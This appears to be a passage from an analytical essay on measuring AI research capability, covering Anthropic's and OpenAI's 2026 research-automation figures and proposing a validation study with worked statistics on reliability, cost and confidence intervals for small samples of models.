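To test research judgment, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the person had chosen better. It rated Mythos Preview's choice better 64% of the time, compared with 51% for a model from five months earlier.

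Anthropic recognises that choosing moments when people had gone wrong makes the models look better. In 127 other moments, when the person's choice was already strong, models won only about 20% of the time. Suppose a model won 64% of the time in the first kind of moment and 20% in the second, and every decision fell into one of these two groups. The model would beat the researchers overall only if fewer than about a third of their decisions were strong.

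In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how their output with Mythos Preview compared with what it would be without AI. The median estimate was about four times as much, though the company believes the true figure was somewhat lower. These self-estimates of output don't measure how much faster the company makes discoveries.

In September 2026 Anthropic added a measure of the share of its research that AI carries out. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning that it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. The share was less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the figure on Slack messages and other internal records, and found no area where Claude worked fully autonomously. The measure covers who does the work, so it could rise even if research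 quality stayed the same or fell.

The same month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled person several days. But in the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The success rate for such tasks therefore overstates what the agents could do alone.

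An AI classifier judged whether the tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome. Open-ended research is especially likely to have an uncertain outcome, so the published rates probably reflect engineering more than research. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' work, and people decided which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise less than its counts of code and experiments.

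### Designing a validation study

None of these trials produces a validity coefficient. Researchers who want to estimate one should fix the criterion before any model starts work, because otherwise they could choose whichever measure gave the result they wanted. The agent's personas paper, for example, scored 3 out of 4 for originality but only 2 out of 6 overall. A reasonable criterion would be experts' average rating of how much a project adds to knowledge, with a separate check that other people can reproduce the main result. This would still be a substitute for the project's real contribution.

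The projects should use unpublished questions to avoid contamination. In some, the agent should also have to find its own problem, since tests of scientific reasoning have usually left that out. Every agent should get the same budget and no human help. If an agent does get help, the study should record it and count it against the result.

The judges should be experts who don't know whether a person or an AI did the work. Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers knew the questions extremely well but also knew that AI had written the papers. Si and colleagues' reviewers didn't know the source of the ideas but spent a median of only 45 minutes on each review. A new study could give other specialists a full day per project and mix in human projects on the same questions. The human projects would also show how harsh and inconsistent the judges are, as the previously accepted fixes did for METR. An editor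 might have to rewrite all the papers in one style, because the agents' prose could reveal which papers they wrote.

AI judges would be much cheaper, but *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI-written reviews focus more on technical validity and less on novelty than expert reviews do. Scores from AI judges might therefore be too high for careful but unoriginal work.

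Each model should complete many projects, because a single result depends partly on luck and partly on how well the question suits the model. Suppose lasting differences between models have a variance of 1, the fit between a model and a question has a variance of 1, and luck and disagreement between judges add a variance of 2 to each run. The table shows how reliable a model's average would be after 20 runs.

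| How the 20 runs are divided | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|
| 20 runs on one question | 0.48 |
| 4 runs on each of 5 questions | 0.77 |
| 1 run on each of 20 questions | 0.87 |

New questions are therefore more useful than repeats, although some repeats are needed to measure the effect of luck. Running 12 models 20 times each, with a budget of $3,000 per run, would cost $720,000, excluding the cost of the judges and the experiments' computing.

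The analysis should then test incremental validity, which is how much a component test improves prediction beyond a general capability score. Suppose the general score correlates at 0.6 with research performance, and a test of choosing hypotheses correlates at 0.5. If the two tests correlate with each other at 0.8, using both raises the correlation with research performance only from 0.600 to 0.601. If they correlate at 0.3, using both raises it to 0.69. The models should also come from one generation, because mixing generations inflates the correlations.

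Researchers should compare each model's best results as well as its average. Suppose one model's projects average 5 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another's average 4.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the best of 20 projects will score about 5.9 for the first model and 7.3 for the second. A laboratory that wanted one good discovery would choose the second. New judges should re-rate the top projects, because the highest scores usually owe something to luck.

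### The problem with twelve models

Even a well-designed study would have few models to compare. Suppose that 12 models take a component test and complete the projects, and that the two measures correlate at 0.6. The usual way to calculate the margin of error starts by converting the correlation to

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

With n models, z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). Here z is 0.693 and its standard error is 1/√9, or 0.333. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 0.040 to 1.346. Converted back to correlations, these limits are about 0.04 and 0.87. The test might therefore explain anywhere from almost none to about three-quarters of the variance in research performance.

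The table shows how slowly the interval narrows as the number of models increases.

| Independent models | 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 12 | 0.04 to 0.87 |
| 30 | 0.31 to 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.39 to 0.75 |
| 150 | 0.49 to 0.69 |

These figures assume that the models are independent, but models from the same developer often share training data and methods. If 12 models provided only as much information as six independent ones, the interval would run from −0.41 to 0.95. It would be even harder to show that a component test predicts research performance better than the general score alone does (incremental validity). With 12 independent models, the test's correlation with research performance, after controlling for the general score, would have to be at least 0.60 to be statistically significant.

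Adding older models would increase the sample but bring back the differences between generations. Researchers could also compare the 240 runs rather than the models, to see whether runs with better hypotheses produced better papers. This would help predict which runs succeed, but it wouldn't show which model to choose.

Experiments can also show which components matter, using only one model. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas didn't improve the results, so choosing a starting point probably wasn't what limited the agents on these tasks, although they were free to abandon the human idea after trying it. In a similar experiment with unpublished questions, an expert could tell half of the agents when to drop an approach and start again. If those agents wrote much better papers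 than the rest, the agents' main weakness would be judging when to change direction.
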